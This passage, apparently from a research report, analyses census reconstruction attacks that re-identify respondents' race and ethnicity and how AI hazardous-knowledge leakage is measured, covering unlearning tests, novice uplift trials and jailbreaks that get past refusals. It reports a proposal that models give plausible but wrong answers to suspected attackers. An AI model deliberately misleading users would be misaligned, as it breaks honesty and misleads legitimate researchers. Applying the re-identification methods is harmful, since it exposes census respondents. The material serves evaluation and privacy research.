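- Nobody else in the data has the same public details but different private ones.
- The data cover everyone, so the attacker knows that the two men are included.
- The reconstructions don't also contain false records with the same public details and different private ones.

They argue that the third condition fails because the attack produces so many false records. That condition is stricter than an attacker needs, since false alternatives barely hinder the attacker if they rank far below the true record. But without calibrated scores, the attacker doesn't know how far down the ranking to trust.

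The first condition is a bigger problem. A high rank suggests that somebody has a certain combination of details, but not that everyone with the same public details has it. In Muralidhar's block with ten men aged 25 to 29, for example, an attacker could be sure that the block had a Black, non-Hispanic man of that age and still not know whether a particular one of the ten was Black.

The reply by Dick and colleagues is weak for the census records in these tests. An attacker who already knows someone's block, sex and age mainly has race and ethnicity left to learn. When hundreds of people share a record, the attacker could often guess these from the neighbourhood. Removing one person's response would hardly change that guess, so the guess would not count as a leak by the Bureau's standard.

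The argument is stronger for detailed surveys. A blind guesser would often be wrong about a man's income, and the man gets little protection from sharing his record with one other man. Dick and colleagues also ran their attack on data from the Bureau's American Community Survey, with 16 to 21 details per person. Starting from random values, the attack beat even the strongest baseline. But that survey covers only a sample of the population, so the attacker would also have to know that the man took part.

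### When only one solution exists

For many census blocks, an attacker doesn't need to rank reconstructions because only one fits the tables. To find these blocks, Abowd and colleagues had a solver look for two reconstructions that both fit the tables but differ in as many records as possible. If the largest possible difference is zero, the reconstruction is unique.

In the final version of their study, published in 2025, this was true for 70% of the inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents. Those blocks hold less than a third of the population because they are small, averaging about 22 people compared with about 114 in the rest. Nationwide, no reconstruction that fitted the tables could be wrong about more than 20.1% of the records. These figures use age groups, so Muralidhar's many possible assignments of exact ages don't affect them.

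An attacker can use the uniqueness test as a verifier to identify which blocks to trust before acting on any record. The test requires only the published tables and a computer. With more tables, the attacker can verify more records. An earlier analysis without two of the race tables found unique solutions for 65% of blocks, and adding those tables made the records of another 14.3 million people certain.

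Some of the reconstruction doesn't need a solver. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the Bureau's new method, shows how to calculate the number of Asian, Hispanic women aged 22 in a particular block from published tables with simple arithmetic. But to attach a name with confidence, an attacker also needs someone whose combination of sex and age is unique in their block. Abowd and colleagues found that 44% of people are unique in this way by exact age, which the block tables don't provide for anyone over 21.

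The Bureau's strongest evidence concerns people who are the only resident of their sex and age group in their block, whose block has only one possible reconstruction, and whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination in the block.

| | Accurate outside data | Commercial data |
|---|---|---|
| People in this group | 3.36 million | 0.91 million |
| Putative re-identifications | 2.42 million | 0.59 million |
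| Confirmed re-identifications | 2.30 million | 0.56 million |
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Precision of guessing in proportion to the block's mix | 20% | 21% |

The study's abstract states that an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. More exactly, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million, or 68% of the 3.4 million. With commercial data, it was correct for 560,000 people, less than 1% of the 68.5 million confirmed re-identifications in the whole population. But these 560,000 are much better evidence of a leak than the others, because guessing does so badly for these people.

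Even the 95% may be somewhat higher than an attacker's real success rate, because the Bureau used people's true answers to decide who belonged to the group. An attacker would have to pick people who look unusual in the reconstruction, and some of them might really have the same race and ethnicity as most of their neighbours. The published results don't show how often this would happen.

The group also leaves out people about whom the attack gives useful but less certain answers. Among people who differ from the majority in blocks of fewer than 100 residents, precision was above 50% for groups totalling 23.8 million people, at least 32.6 percentage points better than proportional guessing. An attacker who loses little from a mistake could act on these answers without a unique solution.

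### What a unique solution can't verify

Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere to protect the data. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that the reconstruction targeted the swapped records rather than the original ones. A unique solution therefore proves what was in the swapped file, which may differ from what the block's residents wrote on their forms.

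The difference matters most in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 74% of the swapped file's records matched the originals by age group, compared with 99% in blocks of 1,000 or more. Unusual households were also more likely to be swapped, according to *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025). The records that would best identify someone were therefore the most likely to have come from another address.

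Swapping protected some of these people. In the test with accurate outside data, 28% of the 3.36 million had no matching record in their block, probably because the Bureau had moved their households. When the researchers instead swapped 5% of households without targeting small blocks, only 5% of the group had no match. But if a matching record remained in the block, its race and ethnicity were nearly always right.

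Muralidhar objects that using the confidential census file as the attacker's outside data favours the Bureau's claims. In the test with accurate data, the attacker's ages and addresses do come from the confidential file that the Bureau uses to check the answers, so the test is a worst case rather than a realistic attack. The test with commercial data doesn't have this problem, and its precision for the most vulnerable group was the same.

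The Bureau also repeated its attack after protecting the 2010 data with the 2020 method, which adds noise. For the most vulnerable group, precision fell from 95% to about 22%, roughly the same as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households would have left precision at 78%. The noise works partly by taking away the attacker's way to verify answers, since a solution that fits the noisy tables exactly may still be wrong about the people counted.

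### Proving part of a solution

An attacker may be able to prove some facts about a block even when many solutions fit its tables. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generate-then-Verify*, using synthetic household records for 500 typical blocks. Each record had ten attributes, including home ownership, household size and the householder's age. None of the blocks had a unique solution.

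Their attack first generates up to 100 solutions for a block and keeps only the claims that are true in all of them, such as "exactly one household here is a couple who rent and have a child". Each remaining claim could still be false in some other solution, so the attack uses a solver to search for one that fits the tables but makes the claim false. If none exists, the claim must be true.

In about 40% of the blocks, this proved the existence of at least one household with a unique combination of eight attributes. With six attributes, the share was about 80%. Only 13 complete records among the 4,930 households could be proven. One proven claim describes a woman in Baldwin County, Alabama, who lives alone, owns her home without a mortgage, is White and Hispanic, and is between 65 and 75.

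Few of these claims would have been good guesses, because for most numbers of attributes, the typical claim had less than a 2% chance of being true of a random set of households from the same tract or state. The attack can therefore establish claims about unusual households with certainty, whereas the ranking by Dick and colleagues assigns the highest confidence to common records.

Withholding every count of exactly one would reduce the problem but not remove it. When Liu and colleagues tried this in 250 blocks, the number of households they could single out by six attributes fell from 669 to 249.

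A proven claim does not include a name. Someone who knows that an older woman lives alone in the Alabama block could learn from it that she has no mortgage, but only if no other resident fits that description. The published 2010 tables also came from swapped records, so the woman in the claim might live somewhere else.

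## Hazardous knowledge: can the user tell a right answer from a wrong one?

A user who doubts a model's answer about dangerous biology or breaking into software can check it in the scientific literature, ask an expert or a second model, or try it out. Someone who wants to check a claim about a stranger's medical history rarely has these options.

How hard it is to check an answer depends on the user's skill. A virologist may spot a wrong step in a laboratory plan within a minute, while a beginner may need weeks of failed experiments to find it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from language models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

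The baseline also differs because much hazardous knowledge is already in textbooks and papers. A model adds only what the same person couldn't have found without it. The best studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

### Four options and many guesses

Each question in WMDP, the test set by Li and colleagues, has four options. Someone who picks an option at random k times, with repeats allowed, picks the right one at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^k.

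| Random picks | Chance that the right option is among them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 16 | 99% |

A model that knows nothing could therefore score 90% on presence at 8.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured leak@k on WMDP's biology questions for two versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. One was unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a random direction. The RMU model's score rose with k when sampling was random enough, while the NPO model scored 26% at every k and every sampling setting.

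Neither result shows how much hazardous knowledge the models retain. A model with none would also have a rising score if its guesses varied. The NPO model's score was flat because extra samples produced no new right answers. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time. Two models that equally lack the knowledge could score 26% and 99% at k = 16 just because one always repeats its guess and the other doesn't.

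A majority vote better distinguishes a model with some knowledge from a random guesser here. Suppose a model picks the right option with probability 0.4 and each of the three wrong ones with probability 0.2. The right option appears at least once in 16 samples 99.97% of the time, compared with 99% for the random guesser. But a majority vote over 128 samples would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with 25% for the random guesser.

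Asking for written answers removes most lucky guesses, since the model no longer has four options to choose from. Reisizadeh and colleagues had another language model grade each response against the correct answer, from 1 (uninformative) to 3 (explicitly supports the answer). The RMU model again leaked more as k grew when sampling was highly random, but almost nothing when sampling was close to greedy. The NPO model wrote gibberish and scored zero.

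The RMU result is better evidence that some knowledge survived. However, a model might infer some of the answers from general biology, and WMDP has no retrained reference model to show how many. In one example, the RMU model chose a wrong option but revealed relevant information in its explanation. A user without the answer key would have to work out which part to believe.

### How well novices choose

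In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with several leading models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually completed one longer task under one of the two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

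Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On a virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without models scored 22.2%.

Lucky guesses matter less on this test than on WMDP because participants had to identify every correct statement in a list. With ten statements, a random answer is completely right about once in a thousand tries.

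The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Some novices may have rejected right answers, and others may have asked questions that didn't produce them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the novices' judgment may have lowered their scores. About 83% of the novices with models had tried to verify the information they got.

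The one clear exception was a set of difficult questions called Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted in full online.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Novices who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time if they had models and about 35% of the time if they had only the internet. An attacker who acted only on answers they felt certain about would still be wrong more than half the time.

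### Having the right materials and using them

A biological project requires more than written answers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew how much a model with such results would help a novice in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. About half had language models as well as the internet, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

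Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete answers.

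*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial's records by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, shows how giving credit for any correct answer among several can hide this problem. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before assembling them. The original analysis counted the choice as correct if the right pieces were among those a participant requested. Many participants had requested several pieces, so the researchers checked laboratory notebooks to see which ones each person used in their last attempt.

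| Participants with access to models | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Had the right pieces among those requested | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The right answer was therefore present 93% of the time, but only 55% of people chose correctly. This changes the explanation for the failures. If 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage would be 21%, and the main obstacle would seem to be a lack of practical skill. If only 29 had a workable plan, that rate was 41%. As acknowledged in the reanalysis, the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway.

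Better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can give users hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes mid-2025 models had made, and handled poor prompts better. The trial's result may therefore understate what novices could do with current models.

### Answers obtained past refusals

Some people try to get dangerous information with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal. An evaluator who counts every non-refusal as a success may be counting wrong answers too.

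*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested this using questions with known answers, including mathematics problems and WMDP's biology questions. The researchers made models refuse questions they could normally answer, applied jailbreaks, and measured the "tax", which is the accuracy lost compared with the models' normal answers. In one example, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation, but its reasoning was wrong.

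The loss of accuracy was about as large in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. These models date from 2024, so the size of the loss may be different today. Jailbroken answers can still be useful, because even a model that has lost accuracy may give more accurate answers than its user could.

In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, access to models helped participants considerably, and 89.6% of those with access gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The paper argues that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better than refusals, since a determined user recognises a refusal and looks elsewhere. Wrong answers would work only on users who can't tell that they are wrong, and would also mislead honest researchers whom the model mistook for attackers.

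### How Anthropic scores repeated attempts

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, in September. Their *System Card* (2026) reports biology and cybersecurity tests, most of which average results over repeated attempts.

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | How repeated attempts count | What decides whether an attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Mean score over all trials | An answer key |
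| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Number of targets for which a design passed | An automatic grader |
| ExploitBench: exploiting 41 known software flaws | Mean number of stages reached per attempt, plus a count of complete exploits | Programs that check the result mechanically |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Share of trials that found a flaw, plus a count of top scores | Whether the program crashes, and how much control the attacker gains |

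None of these scores takes a majority vote. On the virology questions, Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.58, well above the experts' 0.221.

The DNA-screening test comes closest to counting any hit. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion once, for one of ten targets. Anthropic gives the test little weight and plans to drop it, because the grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. Extra attempts give such a grader more chances to pass a bad design.

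ExploitBench also has a score that pools three randomly chosen attempts at each flaw. From the description, a stage seems to count if any of the three attempts reached it, so the score would measure presence at 3.

The model produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, or 54%. Because one working exploit is enough, an attacker would care more about the share of flaws the model exploits at least once than about this average. With five attempts per flaw, that share would be about 98% if the model had the same chance on every flaw, but 54% if it always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the rest.

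Anthropic's stated reasons mostly concern what it tests and how it prevents cheating. It ran the cybersecurity tests with safeguards off because the underlying capability matters most for its risk assessment. ExploitBench reruns each exploit under different memory layouts so that a solution copied from one lucky run doesn't count.

For biology, Anthropic also relies on people's judgment. Outside experts rated how much the model helped them plan catastrophic scenarios. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. The reviewers found that some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more and that some figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

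They also found that the model kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it, so agreement between its answers would be poor evidence that the answers were right.

Trials of written plans have a similar weakness, because a plan can improve a great deal and still contain several mistakes that its author can't see. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes another trial. People who used that model had an average of 4.3 critical failures in their virology plans, compared with 6.6 for users of an older model.

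Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helped a novice more than another company's model, Kimi K3, did. Kimi K3 served as the baseline so that the trial would measure how much releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful plan should contain. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

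### When a task confirms its own success

In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the model must break into part of the Firefox browser and copy a secret to another folder. The attacker can check whether the copy is there, so presence at k is the right measure, as it is for passwords that an attacker can test on a login page.

An exploit that passes the Firefox test might fail in a real attack on an ordinary computer, because the test leaves out some of the browser's defences. Attackers who have a copy of the software can try exploits privately, but a failed attempt on somebody else's live system may alert the defenders.

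In some biology tasks, people can also tell whether they succeeded. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could repeat the tasks as often as they liked. In the DNA-assembly task, they could send in several samples a day and get the test results within 24 hours.

Even so, nearly half of those who requested materials were still using the wrong pieces in their last attempt. They could tell from a failed test that the product was wrong, but not whether the materials, the method or their technique had caused the failure. Each new attempt in a laboratory takes days, whereas an attacker can change one thing in a failed exploit and run it again in seconds.

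The two fields differ mainly in how easy it is to test an answer and how much a failed test reveals. A question about biological data resembles a hacking task if a computer can check the answer. A hacking plan that depends on deceiving a particular employee is closer to a laboratory protocol, since the attacker may get only one try.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a project has ten steps, and each requires one right answer. At each step, the model's list includes the right answer 98% of the time, and the user picks it 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

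counting any hit: 0.98^10 ≈ 82%

counting the user's choice: 0.80^10 ≈ 11%

A gap of 18 percentage points at each step becomes more than a sevenfold difference over the whole project.

A user who chooses well at one step probably chooses well at others, so the steps are probably not independent. Suppose half of the users pick the right answer 98% of the time and the other half 62% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the first group completes the project 82% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. Overall, about 41% succeed, rather than the 11% expected if the steps were independent. An average over novices is therefore a poor guide to how well the most capable users would do.

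Feedback can also help the user identify the right answers. If the user learned immediately at every step whether an answer was right, and could retry without penalty, they could work through each list and succeed 82% of the time. If only five of the steps gave such feedback, the chance would be about 30% (0.98^5 × 0.80^5).

If the user learned the result only at the end, feedback would hardly help, because five candidates at each of ten steps would make 5^10 possible plans, or nearly ten million. Most real projects fall somewhere in between. The DNA-assembly task had tests along the way, but a single test often checked several decisions at once.

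### Letting another model choose

A user who can't judge the answers could ask a second model to do it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between presence at k and the accuracy of the judge's choices.

The gap between producing a right answer and picking it out can be large. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) drew 16 samples for each of a set of hard geometry problems. The right answer was among the samples for 68.9% of the problems, but a method that combined the samples to choose an answer was right on only 38.0%. When the right answer was there, the method found it about 55% of the time. The gap between the two rates grew from 22.5 percentage points with eight samples to 30.9 with 16.

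Right answers were hardest to find when they were rare. When only one of the 16 samples was right, the combining method chose it 4.9% of the time, less often than a random pick would (6.3%). Taking the highest-scoring sample found it 14.8% of the time. When at least three samples were right, the combining method did better than taking the highest-scoring one, by about eight percentage points. Trained judges and groups of judges helped in some settings, but none came close to finding every right answer.

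The samples alone may contain no clue about which answer is right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a simple case. Suppose one of several possible actions is wrong, and a model proposes all of them equally often regardless of which one it is. Drawing more samples then can't help the user identify the wrong action. The user needs another signal, such as a test, a proof checker or a judge that knows something about the subject.

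A judge that makes mistakes also limits what extra samples can achieve. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32%.

Drawing more samples gives the user more accepted answers, but two-thirds of them are still wrong. Checking every answer three times and taking the majority verdict raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 32% to about 65% if the judge's mistakes are random each time, but the share stays at 32% if the judge makes the same mistakes every time.

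*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that repeated checking backfires when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This could happen if a judge usually accepts a convincing but false laboratory protocol, because more checks would make its acceptance almost certain.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of research on how to allocate computing power, recommends measuring presence, selection ability and single-answer accuracy separately. It also warns that choosing among more samples can make the result worse, because it can turn up answers that the judge scores highly for the wrong reasons.

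### When the chooser is an expert

Developers can't know who will end up using a model, which is the main argument for assuming that the user is very good at picking out the right answer. The argument applies most clearly to models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall them and someone could later use a better judge to sort through their answers. A trained team may also gain where a novice would not. Anthropic judged that, without safeguards, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

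One of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 suggests how much expertise such a team would need. Teams of PhD biologists and people skilled at using language models designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, partly because they noticed technical details the model had missed. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

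This is limited evidence about weapons because it comes from only five teams working on a defensive task. Still, it suggests that people with general training can do much of the choosing, and that an evaluator who tests only novices could underestimate the risk.

However, an expert who can recognise the right answer on a list might have found it without the model. A stronger model that can pick out the right answer can often produce it too. In both cases, counting every right answer on the list as a leak attributes knowledge to the weaker model that the expert or stronger model supplied. WMDP is the extreme case because each question comes with four options, so an expert who picks the right one has learned nothing from the model.

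Counting any correct answer as a leak makes more sense when a correct answer is much easier to recognise than to produce, as with a working exploit or a calculation that a user can check with a standard program. A long laboratory protocol is usually harder to check, since even an expert may not be sure it works until someone tries it.

An evaluator could measure what a model adds by giving similar experts the same task, some with the model and some without. Expert ratings are a weaker substitute because they depend so much on who does the rating. Of the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a zero.
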